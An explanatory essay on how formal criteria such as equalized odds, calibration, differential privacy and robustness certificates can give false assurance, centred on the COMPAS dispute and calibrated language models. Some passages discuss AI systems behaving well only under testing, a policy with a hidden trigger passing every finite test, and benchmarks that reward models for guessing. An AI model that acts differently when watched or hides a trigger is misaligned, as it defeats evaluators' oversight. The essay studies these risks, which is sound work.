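# When a Formally Defined Failure Criterion Gives False Assurance about Alignment

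## What a formal criterion promises and how it can mislead

A formal criterion is a mathematical condition that stands in for a worry about a system, for example that a lending model treats one group unfairly or that an AI system will resist shutdown. Researchers can prove or measure whether a system meets the condition, or to what degree. Work on fairness, privacy and computer security relies heavily on such criteria, and researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, write them too. A criterion gives false assurance when people feel confident because a system meets it, but their original worry is still justified.

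In 2017, for example, all modern secured Wi-Fi networks used WPA2, a protocol in which a device and an access point begin with a four-message handshake that gives them a fresh encryption key. Researchers had published proof sketches in 2005 that the key stays secret and that nobody can forge the handshake's messages. In the later key reinstallation attack (KRACK), an attacker within radio range causes the access point to resend the third message, and the device installs the same key again. This resets a counter that should never repeat under one key, so the device encrypts new packets exactly as it encrypted old ones, and the attacker can decrypt them. The attack did not contradict the proofs, since the key never leaked, but the formal models left out when and how often a device should install the key.

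The case has three parts that are easy to confuse. The concern was that strangers might read one's traffic. The criterion was that the key stays secret and the messages cannot be forged. The evidence was a proof that the handshake meets that criterion, though in other cases it might be a measurement or a test. Stronger evidence that the handshake meets the criterion would not have helped, because the criterion did not cover the whole concern. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) separates four tasks: specifying the properties a system should have, validating that they are desirable, building the system, and verifying that it meets the specification. A proof does the last task. Only validation can find a specification gap, which is a difference between what a formal statement means and what its authors or users intended.

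A specification can also be exactly what was intended and still permit harm. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives the example of a self-driving car that is required to move into the correct lane for an approaching turn. The car could meet that requirement perfectly and still cause a collision. A separate safety requirement is that it not cross a lane boundary if doing so would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

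### Four criteria

Equal error rates across groups are a fairness criterion. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call their version equalized odds. Let Y be 1 if a borrower will default, Ŷ be 1 if the model flags the borrower as a likely defaulter, and A be the borrower's group. Then for y = 0 and y = 1:

Pr[Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y] = Pr[Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y]

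When y = 0, this requires equal false positive rates, where the rate is the share of people wrongly flagged among those who would have repaid. If the model wrongly flags 100 of 1,000 such people in one group and 20 of 200 in the other, both rates are 10%. When y = 1, the model must also flag the same share of defaulters in each group.

Calibration concerns predicted probabilities. Among the cases that receive probability p, a fraction p should turn out true:

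Pr[Y = 1 | R = p] = p

where R is the predicted probability. If 200 borrowers receive a default risk of 30%, about 60 of them default. Fairness researchers usually ask for this within each group separately. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) describes a weaker relative, predictive value parity, under which a flag is correct equally often in each group, and so is the absence of a flag.

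Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect what an organisation publishes. In the standard form, which *Information Flows for Athletes' Health and Performance Data* (2024) sets out, M is a procedure that computes a result and usually adds random noise to it, D and D′ are any two datasets that differ in one person's data, and S is any set of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

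Small ε means strong privacy. Suppose δ = 0 and a result has a 10% chance of appearing when a certain person's data is left out. Adding that person's data can raise the chance to about 11% at ε = 0.1, about 27% at ε = 1, and more than 99% at ε = 5, yet all three settings count as differentially private.

A robustness certificate is a proof about a classifier, typically one that labels images, and about one input at a time. For a classifier g, an input x and a radius R, it guarantees that

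g(x + v) = g(x) for every change v with ‖v‖₂ < R

where ‖v‖₂ is the ordinary straight-line length of the change. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, who derive the radius from how the classifier labels noisy copies of the image, give a sense of scale: a change of length 1.0 could alter one pixel by 255, the full range, or 1,000 pixels by 8 each. The certificate guarantees a constant label, which may be constantly wrong.

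### Five ways a met criterion can mislead

A formal criterion may cover only part of the concern. Hardt and colleagues proved this about their own criterion, equalized odds, and about every other test that uses only outcomes, group membership and scores. They constructed two lending situations in which these three variables have exactly the same joint distribution. In the first, the most accurate score combines a record of each applicant's financial activity with the applicant's group, which looks like profiling. In the second, the most accurate score is the applicant's wealth, which differs between groups but directly predicts repayment. The best score that satisfies equalized odds uses the record alone in the first situation, but adjusts every applicant's wealth according to group in the second. People may well judge these two policies differently, but no test of this type can distinguish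 them.

A criterion can conflict with another that covers the rest of the concern. Hardt and colleagues note a theorem that a score calibrated within each group generally does not have equal error rates across groups, so a lender that advertises one property has often given up the other. Criteria from different fields can also conflict. *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (Datta, Nissani and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof that a classifier must be trivial if it satisfies both differential privacy (with δ = 0) and any of several exact fairness criteria.

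A proven guarantee may rest on false assumptions. When the false assumption is part of the mathematical model itself, this is called model misspecification. *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* (Judson and Feigenbaum, 2022) describes how practical encryption schemes rest on problems that researchers believe are hard but cannot prove hard. Even a true assumption may not be enough. Whoever chose the constants in the random-number generator DUAL_EC_DRBG almost certainly did so maliciously, and so bypassed the security argument. Proofs about software also depend on assumptions. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes set an AI agent to attack a compression program that other AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Over 105 million test runs, the agent found no memory errors in the program's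 own code, but it found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, which every proof about a running Lean program depends on.

A guarantee may hold for one use or one record but not for many. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) notes that privacy losses add up. Ten releases from the same data at ε = 1 each can together amount to ε = 10, which raises the factor e^ε from about 2.7 to about 22,000. The unit of privacy, meaning what counts as one record, matters just as much, because a guarantee for a single message gives much weaker protection to someone who wrote thousands. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) makes a similar argument about AI systems. Failures too rare to notice in one conversation accumulate over deployment (a one-in-a-million failure happens about a thousand times in a billion uses), and systems that are each aligned can behave badly as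 a group.

Finally, people may think meeting a criterion guarantees more than it does. In its 2025 guidelines for evaluating differential privacy, NIST, the US standards institute, gives the example of a vendor guaranteeing that its software makes it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database. The definition only limits a change in probabilities, and with a large ε it hardly limits even that. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) cites a warning from the developers of differential privacy that a large ε can allow "a form of privacy theatre". The US Census Bureau reported ε = 19.61 for its 2020 redistricting data. According to *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (2026), that figure, with its accompanying δ of 10⁻¹⁰, puts virtually no limit on an attacker's ability to tell two neighbouring datasets apart. However, the Bureau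 had converted the figure from another form of guarantee, which can be considerably tighter, so the reported ε could lead readers to either overestimate or underestimate the protection.

### Why formalise at all

People use formal criteria mainly because the alternatives are worse. Before certificates, researchers defended image classifiers with methods that seemed to work, and other researchers then broke most of them with stronger attacks. Cohen and colleagues observe that researchers could say only that such a defence had withstood a specific attack. A certificate covers every change within its radius, including those made by attacks nobody has invented yet. Certificates also let researchers compare methods. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues' method certified 49% accuracy at radius 0.5 and 37% at radius 1.0, and researchers can calculate the same two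 figures for a rival method. Equalized odds is even easier to check. With two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, an auditor needs estimates of only eight numbers and no access to the model's workings.

A precise criterion can also be refuted and then repaired. The WPA2 proofs covered precisely specified properties, so after KRACK researchers could identify what the proofs had omitted. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* presents a fuller model that includes the handshake, data encryption and their interactions. The model is detailed enough to detect the attack, and it supports the claim that the patched protocol meets its stated guarantees.

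Datta and colleagues object to the whole practice of defining values such as fairness, privacy and transparency mathematically. They argue that mathematical definitions are poor proxies for these values and give the impression that engineers have already built the values in. The second point is right, and much of the evidence on false assurance supports it. But their argument depends on the precision they distrust. The impossibility results they cite are theorems about exact definitions, and nobody could have proved them about "fairness" in the ordinary sense. They also cite a survey in which people who better understood demographic parity, the rule that each group should receive favourable decisions at the same rate, liked it less. That finding is useful, and it was possible only because someone had written the definition down.

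Großmann, a critic of the alignment project as a whole, gives another argument for fixing a criterion in advance. Intentions can't be observed directly, and after a harmful outcome almost anyone can call it unintended. "Misalignment" can then be used to explain every failure but not to predict any. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, in 2000. Its designers would have called the result aligned. If Transformers caused severe harm decades later, the system that invented them would then count as misaligned under a standard based on consequences.

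### What alignment adds

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) defines alignment as the technical problem of keeping the objectives and behaviour of highly capable systems acceptably compatible with human values, including under attack and in conditions unlike those of training. "Human values" is too vague to prove anything about, since it could refer to a person's instructions, intentions, preferences or interests, which can differ. Formal work therefore tends to pick narrower properties. Honesty is roughly not asserting what the system itself represents as false. Corrigibility is a willingness to be corrected or shut down, without resisting or manipulating the operators. Low impact means changing the world no more than the task requires. Unlike "good values", each of these looks like something one could write as a condition on an agent's actions or incentives.

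Another reason to want proof is that alignment researchers have to show that something will not happen. Navaie points out that a 99.9% success rate, which might count as excellent in most fields of AI, may hide the catastrophe in the remaining 0.1%. A capable system might also behave well because it is being tested. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) proves that for any finite set of tests, some policy passes them all and is catastrophically unsafe on an input outside the set. The proof constructs a policy with a hidden trigger on an untested input, so it shows that such a policy exists but not how often training would produce one. This makes the result weaker than it sounds, but it still explains the appeal of a guarantee that covers every input. Such guarantees are hard to obtain. Verifying even simple properties of common neural networks is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in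 the worst case, though Großmann grants that restricted systems may be easier. Once a proof does cover every input, all the remaining doubt is about whether the proved statement is the right one.

### How gaps come to light

A proof or a single constructed counterexample can show that a gap is possible, and sometimes that no system can avoid it, but not how common the gap is. Hardt and colleagues, for example, invented their two lenders to make the numbers match.

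Experiments reveal gaps in particular systems under particular conditions. A successful attack shows that the system, as tested, has the weakness, but a failed attack is only weak evidence that it doesn't, for the reason Cohen and colleagues gave about early defences.

Auditing the formal statement can reveal a gap without running anything. In the compression program, the part that reads archive files had no theorems, and the AI agent found that a 156-byte file could crash it. A list of the functions the proofs covered would have shown where to look. Such checks may be rare in alignment research. In a pilot sample of ten papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, third-party audit or outside attack on its central claim, though ten papers coded by one person are weak evidence.

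Finding out whether a gap has harmed or misled anyone requires observing systems in use. That evidence is the hardest to get and usually the messiest, because many causes act on a deployed system at once. It may also be missing. When its discoverers announced the KRACK attack, they could not tell whether anyone had already used it against a real network.

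## Fairness criteria that cannot all be met at once

The conflict between calibration and equal error rates became a public dispute in 2016, over a tool called COMPAS that estimates whether a defendant will offend again. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answer a questionnaire when they arrive in jail. The software then scores them from 1 to 10, and the county uses the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

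ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how reporters at that news organisation obtained two years of the county's scores and compared them with later arrest records. They treated any score above 4 as a higher-risk rating, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Their counts give these figures:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
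| Base rate (share who reoffended) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (share of reoffenders rated low risk) | 28% | 48% |
| Share of higher-risk ratings that were correct | 63% | 59% |

Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk rating, and the reporters concluded that the tool was biased. *Response to ProPublica*, from the tool's maker Northpointe (now trading as equivant), objects that the reporters' statistics ignored the groups' different base rates and so led to a false finding of bias. The company preferred predictive parity, which compares only how often higher-risk ratings are correct. COMPAS roughly passes this test on the reporters' own figures, with 63% of higher-risk ratings correct for black defendants and 59% for white defendants.

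Both sides had calculated correctly, although *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how the reporters built their two-year dataset. The mistake raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1% and distorted the predictive values, but it had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, which the accusation was based on.

### Why both sides could be right

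Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained the disagreement with one equation, which takes only counting to derive. Suppose a tool assesses n people, and a share p of them, the base rate, will reoffend. The tool misses a share FNR of these reoffenders, so the number of correct flags is

TP = (1 − FNR) × p × n

Let PPV be the share of flagged people whom the tool flagged correctly. Then there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one:

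FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing FP by the (1 − p) × n people who will not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For example, a tool might have a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. If 500 people in the first group will reoffend, the tool flags 300 of them and 200 of the 500 who will not, for a false positive rate of 0.40. If 300 people in the second group will reoffend, it flags 180 of them and 120 of the other 700, for a false positive rate of about 0.17. A flag is equally reliable in both groups and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders, but it is more than twice as likely to flag someone who will not reoffend if that person is in the first group.

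So when base rates differ, a tool that wrongly flags some people cannot have the same PPV, FNR and FPR in both groups. The equation doesn't determine which of the three will differ. If COMPAS had had the same PPV and FNR for black defendants as for white defendants, its FPR for black defendants would have been 38%. The actual figure was 45%, mainly because the tool flagged a larger share of reoffenders among black defendants than among white defendants. Chouldechova estimates that lowering it to the white defendants' 23% with a PPV of 59% would mean missing about 70% of black reoffenders. Another remedy is to give up predictive parity and use a different cutoff for each group, which Chouldechova thinks may be better in some cases.

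Unequal error rates matter most when a rating affects punishment. Under a simple rule that gives low-risk defendants the shortest permitted sentence and high-risk defendants the longest, the average sentences of people who will not reoffend differ between groups by

(longest − shortest) × (difference in false positive rates)

With the COMPAS figures and a range of 12 months, that comes to about two and a half months. Longer criminal records explain only part of the disparity. After adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, Chouldechova found that the odds of a wrong high-risk rating were 1.72 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

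### The theorem for scores

The equation concerns a yes-or-no flag, but the conflict remains when judges are given the probabilities themselves. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) consider three conditions. Scores must be calibrated within each group, the average score among reoffenders must be the same in both groups, and so must the average among non-reoffenders. They proved that a score can meet all three only when the available information allows perfect prediction or the groups have equal base rates.

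The proof is short. Let x be the average score of people who will not reoffend and y the average score of those who will. Calibration implies that a group's average score equals its base rate, because among people with a score of 30%, 30% reoffend, and likewise at every other score. Therefore

(1 − p)x + py = p

which rearranges to

(1 − p)x = p(1 − y)

With a base rate of 0.5, x must equal 1 − y. With a base rate of 0.3, x must be three-sevenths of 1 − y. The only values that satisfy both equations are x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same and have many solutions. One solution gives everybody the base rate as their score, which satisfies all three conditions but is useless to a judge.

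The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to judges who estimate risks in their heads. Other fairness criteria conflict too. Defrance and De Bie (2023) examined seven common criteria for yes-or-no predictions, all requiring exact equality between two groups whose base rates may differ. Any two can hold together, but no useful classifier can meet more than three at once.

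### What it means to pass a fairness test

Readers therefore learn almost nothing from the claim that a tool "passes a fairness test" unless they know which test was used. Northpointe could truthfully say that COMPAS passed while ProPublica truthfully said that it failed, because they used different tests. A company that can choose the test after seeing the results has a good chance of finding one that its product passes.

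equivant presents its objection as a correction of statistical errors, but the disagreement is a moral one. A defendant who will not reoffend can reasonably ask why other people's arrests should make a high-risk label more likely. A judge can just as reasonably want the label to mean the same thing for every defendant. The theorem shows that they can't both have what they want, and it gives no reason to prefer either. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly decline to recommend a criterion, and Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

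Which fairness criterion matters most may well depend on the use. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) compares screening job applications with deciding whom to jail. An employer who wrongly shortlists someone loses an hour on an interview, while a wrong rejection ends the applicant's chances. In a criminal court, wrongly flagging someone can keep them in jail, so equal false positive rates might matter most there. Whoever deploys a tool has to choose a criterion, as officials in Amsterdam did for a model that screened welfare applicants. Calibrated scores can still discriminate, so calibration isn't a safe default.

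### Accepting small differences

Several researchers think people have made too much of the impossibility results. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022) point out that practitioners rarely need exact equality and often accept a gap of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points. They counted the possible combinations of PPV, FPR and FNR for two groups, in steps of one percentage point. They found 3,640 combinations with exact equality, all for groups with equal base rates, and 199,314 with a 10-point margin. With a 5-point margin, they found many solutions for groups whose base rates differed by up to about 20 points.

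For example, suppose 50% of one group and 30% of another reoffend, and a tool misses 30% of reoffenders in both. If its flags are correct 90% of the time in the first group and 85% in the second, the false positive rates are 7.8% and 5.3%, so the groups differ by no more than 5 points on any of the three measures. This is consistent with the approximate version of their theorem that Kleinberg and colleagues proved, in which, as the permitted gaps shrink towards zero, the criteria can be met only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. They did not work out how far a case can be from those conditions when the permitted gaps are of ordinary size, and Bell and colleagues show that it can be a long way.

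Margins set in percentage points can still allow large relative differences. In the example, harmless people in the first group are still about one and a half times as likely to be wrongly flagged. The example also assumes a much more accurate tool than COMPAS. If the white defendants' figures are held fixed, the equation implies that COMPAS can come within 5 points on all three measures only if it misses at least 52% of black reoffenders, up from 28%. Some people would accept that increase and others wouldn't, so using margins still involves a moral choice.

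Bell and colleagues also looked for solutions in five real datasets, covering 16 prediction tasks. For each task, an optimiser searched for a way to select a given number of people that made all three measures nearly equal across groups and was no less accurate. For many tasks it found one whatever the number. It found none for a Ukrainian-language exam, where the base rates were about 4% for female and 11% for male students. Dividing people by race and sex together usually widens the gaps in base rates and leaves fewer solutions. More importantly, the optimiser was given everyone's outcome, so although nearly fair selections often exist, a model that has to predict the outcomes might not find them.

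### Two outputs, or many criteria

Another reply applies each criterion to a different output. Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, require the score to be calibrated and the flag that a decision-maker derives from it to have equal error rates across groups. Suppose the base rates are again 50% and 30%, and a flag catches 70% of reoffenders and wrongly catches 20% of non-reoffenders in both groups. In the first group, 78% of flagged people and 27% of unflagged people reoffend. In the second, the figures are 60% and 14%. If each person's score is the reoffending rate for their group and flag status, the scores are calibrated, and a cutoff of 50% for both groups reproduces the flags with their equal error rates.

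The method needs sufficiently informative data, but Reich and Vijaykumar applied it to COMPAS and eliminated the error-rate gaps while keeping the scores calibrated. This improves on choosing one criterion and ignoring the other. However, a flag in the example is correct 78% of the time in one group and 60% in the other, so the tool fails predictive parity, the test Northpointe relied on. Reich and Vijaykumar acknowledge this drawback. The average scores of non-reoffenders also still differ (0.37 and 0.23), as the theorem requires.

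The options are worse when both requirements apply to the score itself. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues showed in *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) that a calibrated score can equalise at most one kind of error, such as false positives. The best way to do this is to pick people at random from the group with the more accurate predictions and replace their scores with the group's average. Pleiss and colleagues find this unsatisfactory, especially in medicine or criminal justice, because the tool ignores information about people chosen at random.

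*Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) proposes keeping all the inconsistent criteria and reporting them side by side, with a stated tolerance for each. It argues that different criteria represent different people's moral views, that no single criterion fully captures fairness, and that training a model on several conflicting objectives stops it from exploiting the quirks of one. The first two arguments are convincing. The third is more speculative for fairness, because some of the evidence comes from other kinds of task, such as training one model to label objects in a scene and estimate their distance. The proposal is a sensible protection against false assurance, because a company that has to publish every result cannot advertise only the good one. But someone still has to set the tolerances, and allowing large differences in false positive rates but only small ones in predictive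 value would settle the COMPAS dispute in Northpointe's favour.

### What the criteria leave out

Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness is a property of whole social systems, such as courts and workplaces, and that researchers make an "abstraction error" when they treat it as a property of the software used within them. Choosing different margins does not answer this objection. A defendant is affected by the decision to release, set bail or detain, which a judge makes after seeing the score. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 20% of non-reoffenders in both groups. If judges detain 90% of flagged defendants in one group and 60% in the other, and release everyone else, they needlessly detain 18% of non-reoffenders in the first group and 12% in the second, even though the tool's error rates are equal.

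Error rates also leave out the reasons for a decision. An employer who fires someone because of their race breaks the law, but firing the same person for another reason may be legal, even though the outcome is the same. Selbst and colleagues also cite the US guideline that compares groups' selection rates against an 80% threshold. Researchers have turned this threshold into a fairness measure, but in law it is only a first step, after which the employer can argue that its test is necessary for the job, and the person suing can point to an equally effective test that discriminates less. What counts as discrimination also changes as people argue about it, so developers who build a fixed definition into software are taking a side in that argument.

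The relaxations resolve little of this. Bell and colleagues' margins sometimes make it unnecessary to choose between criteria, but their analysis covers only the tool's output, so it would not account for the judges in the example. Reich and Vijaykumar come closer because they include a person who acts on the score, but that person applies one cutoff to everybody, whereas Selbst and colleagues cite evidence that judges follow recommendations inconsistently. Dai and Xiao allow for moral disagreement, but only where someone has already turned each view into a metric. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) criticises the whole practice of treating fairness as a quantity to trade against accuracy, on the grounds that this leaves out the social system around the model.

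The outcome data come from that system too. COMPAS's critics and defenders both used arrests to measure reoffending, but police never identify many offenders. According to FBI figures cited by Chouldechova, police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch a larger share of offenders in one group than in another, every criterion in the dispute can mislead. Suppose, hypothetically, that 60% of both groups reoffended, and that police arrested 85% of the reoffenders in one group and 65% in the other. The recorded base rates would be 51% and 39%, the same as in the COMPAS data, even though both groups reoffended at the same rate. Nobody has shown that this happened in Broward County, but none of the fairness criteria could detect it.

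The criteria are still useful. ProPublica found a real disparity by counting false positives, and a similar count of needless detentions could expose judges who use a fair tool unfairly. But that count is harder to make, because a defendant in jail has little opportunity to reoffend, so nobody learns whether the detention was necessary. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (Kilbertus, 2021) treats this as a general problem, since the outcome can often be seen only after one of the possible decisions.

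Selbst and colleagues recommend including judges and institutions in the analysis. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) extends their critique to AI safety research. According to the paper, that research does consider how a system changes its social surroundings, but in a narrowly formal way. Selbst and colleagues accept that a wider analysis can make guarantees less general, since a guarantee that accounts for one county's judges may not hold in the next.

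## Calibrated predictions that are useless or harmful

Calibration conflicts with equal error rates, and on its own it also guarantees less than people tend to assume. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in some town, and a forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain every day. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. A more skilful forecaster announces 90% on a quarter of days and 10% on the rest, and it rains at exactly those rates. Both forecasters have a calibration error of zero. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call calibration a minimal requirement for this reason.

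### Calibration without any knowledge of the weather

Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather, not even how often it rains, can be calibrated in the long run against any sequence of wet and dry days. This holds even if the sequence is picked by an opponent who has seen every past forecast.

To guarantee calibration, the forecaster has to randomise. An opponent who knows a fixed forecasting rule can work out each forecast in advance and make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%, so that every forecast is at least 50 percentage points out. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) attributes this impossibility result for fixed rules to Oakes, and notes that very little randomness is enough to avoid the problem, such as rounding each forecast up or down at random. This works even if the opponent knows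 the forecaster's method and all past results, as long as they don't know today's random draw.

Hart measures calibration error over T days as

K = Σ (n(d)/T) × |a(d) − d|

where the sum runs over the possible forecasts d, n(d) is the number of days with forecast d, and a(d) is the share of those days on which it rained. For any whole number N, some randomised method keeps the expected value of K at or below 1/N once T reaches N³. An average error of 10 percentage points therefore takes at most 1,000 days, and an error of 1 point at most a million.

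Hart's proof treats forecasting as a game against a "rainmaker". Suppose first that the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy, which may involve chance. The forecaster can then work out each day's probability of rain and round it to the nearest 10%. When the forecast is 70%, the true probability is between 65% and 75%, so over enough such days the share with rain will almost certainly fall between 60% and 80%. So for every strategy of the rainmaker, some forecasting strategy is calibrated to within this margin.

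The forecaster needs a single strategy that does well against every rainmaker. Having a good reply to each rainmaker does not usually guarantee that such a strategy exists, but here it does, by von Neumann's minimax theorem. In a game with finitely many moves, if a player can achieve a certain expected score by replying to each randomised strategy of the opponent, then the player also has one randomised strategy that achieves at least that expected score against all of them. Forecasting over a fixed number of days, with a fixed list of permitted forecasts, is such a game. The proof shows only that the strategy exists, but other researchers have since constructed explicit ones.

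An average calibration error of 10 points over nearly three years is therefore no evidence that a forecaster knows any meteorology. A bad calibration record still shows that people should not trust the stated probabilities as they are.

### Calibrated scores that discriminate

An uninformative score can also do harm, and someone may choose it for that purpose. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a hypothetical bank that wants to refuse black applicants without using race. The bank scores people by neighbourhood alone and ignores their income and credit history. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole districts.

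Suppose a lender approves anyone whose estimated probability of repaying is at least 0.8:

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| True repayment probabilities | half 0.9, half 0.5 | half 0.9, half 0.8 |
| Score based on district alone | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Approved using individual probabilities | half | all |
| Approved using the district score | none | all |

The district scores are perfectly calibrated because they match the share of applicants who would repay, 70% in A and 85% in B. But the lender refuses every good borrower in A while approving people in B who are less likely to repay than those borrowers. If the mix of good and bad borrowers in each district is the same for both races, the scores are also calibrated within each race. If, in addition, 80% of black applicants and 20% of white applicants live in A, the lender would approve 60% of black applicants and 90% of white applicants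 using individual probabilities, but 20% and 80% using district scores.

Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that the bank gives up profit by doing this. Suppose a repaid loan earns 1 unit and a default costs 4, so the bank breaks even at a repayment probability of 0.8. With 100 applicants in each district, it earns 25 units instead of 50. A bank that cared only about money would want the better score, but an inexperienced developer who leaves out useful data can cause the same harm unintentionally.

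The trick also works without districts. Replacing people's scores with their group's average, as Pleiss and colleagues did to equalise one kind of error, can also favour a group. If the average white defendant is below the threshold for detention, giving all white defendants the average score means that judges detain none of them. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) warns that an auditor who has only scores and outcomes cannot detect such manipulation; the auditor would also need the information that the lender ignored.

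Corbett-Davies and Goel would instead estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible from all available data and apply one threshold to everyone. Such scores are usually calibrated, but they regard this as incidental to what makes the policy fair. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, go further, arguing that scores that mean different things for different groups are sometimes not unfair. In one of their cases, a decision-maker uses such scores but no group is worse off as a result, so Loi and Heitz see no discrimination. If they are right, neither passing nor failing a calibration test establishes whether the scores are fair.

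### Why a calibrated language model makes false statements

In language models, calibration can conflict with accuracy. Developers first train a model to predict text, and this "pretraining" tends to make it calibrated in the sense that statements it generates with a given probability appear, on average, with about that probability in real text. Kalai and Vempala proved that a model calibrated in this sense must produce some false statements, or hallucinations.

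Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody can deduce from other facts. Suppose that 20% of such statements in the training data appear exactly once. By a standard statistical estimate, about 20% of the statements in future text will then be ones that the training data did not contain. A model that never generated an unseen statement would be giving a probability of zero to a fifth of real text, which is poor calibration. So a calibrated model generates unseen statements about 20% of the time. The training data give no clue as to which of these are true, and the false possibilities vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of what it generates in this category is false. Roughly,

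hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small terms

The small terms shrink as the training set grows and as false statements outnumber true ones by more.

The theorem assumes error-free training data, which strengthens the conclusion because real errors would only add to the problem. More importantly, it assumes that all unseen statements are about equally likely, or at least that none is far likelier than the rest. With only a weaker version of this assumption, as *Innovation* (2026) points out, the bound becomes empty once the training set is large enough. The theorem also doesn't explain why models invent titles of published articles, which usually appear many times in the training data, or why they get arithmetic wrong, so these errors must have other causes.

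The theorem also does not make hallucination inevitable. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) extends the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". It then describes a system that never hallucinates because it combines a database of answers with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This system is badly calibrated as a predictor of text, but users might well prefer it. Conversely, a model that gives every plausible text the same probability has zero error on the paper's measure of calibration without any knowledge of the language, which is equivalent to forecasting 30% every day.

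Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compared two OpenAI models on 4,326 factual questions:

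| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini wins on accuracy, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer cost a point, it would score −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini −5.

The team proposes stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points, and a model that is right with probability p has an expected score of p − 3(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 0.75. The team tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9 points, so each would have scored higher by declining every question. This is good evidence that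 the models are overconfident about obscure facts. It is less clear how much the remedy would help in ordinary use, since the team concedes that users rarely say how sure they want a model to be.

### What a good calibration score leaves open

Most measurements of calibration in language models concern a different kind, in which a model states its confidence in an answer and researchers check how often it is right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses ten bins and notes that the results are sensitive to the number of bins. With one bin, a model would have no calibration error if it claimed 100% confidence on half its answers and got half of those right, and claimed 50% on the rest and got them all right, because its confidence and accuracy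 would both average 75%.

Calibration error, even when measured correctly, does not show how often a model hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that always reports 0% confidence. Its calibration error is zero if all its answers are wrong and the maximum if they are all correct.

Actual measurements show milder versions of this gap. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) asked models to forecast real events and found that strong ones had calibration errors of 0.05 or less. Their accuracy was less impressive when measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). The models scored between 0.18 and 0.22, only modestly better than the 0.25 anyone can get by answering 50% every time. However, prediction markets did about as well as the best models, so the events may have been hard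 to predict.

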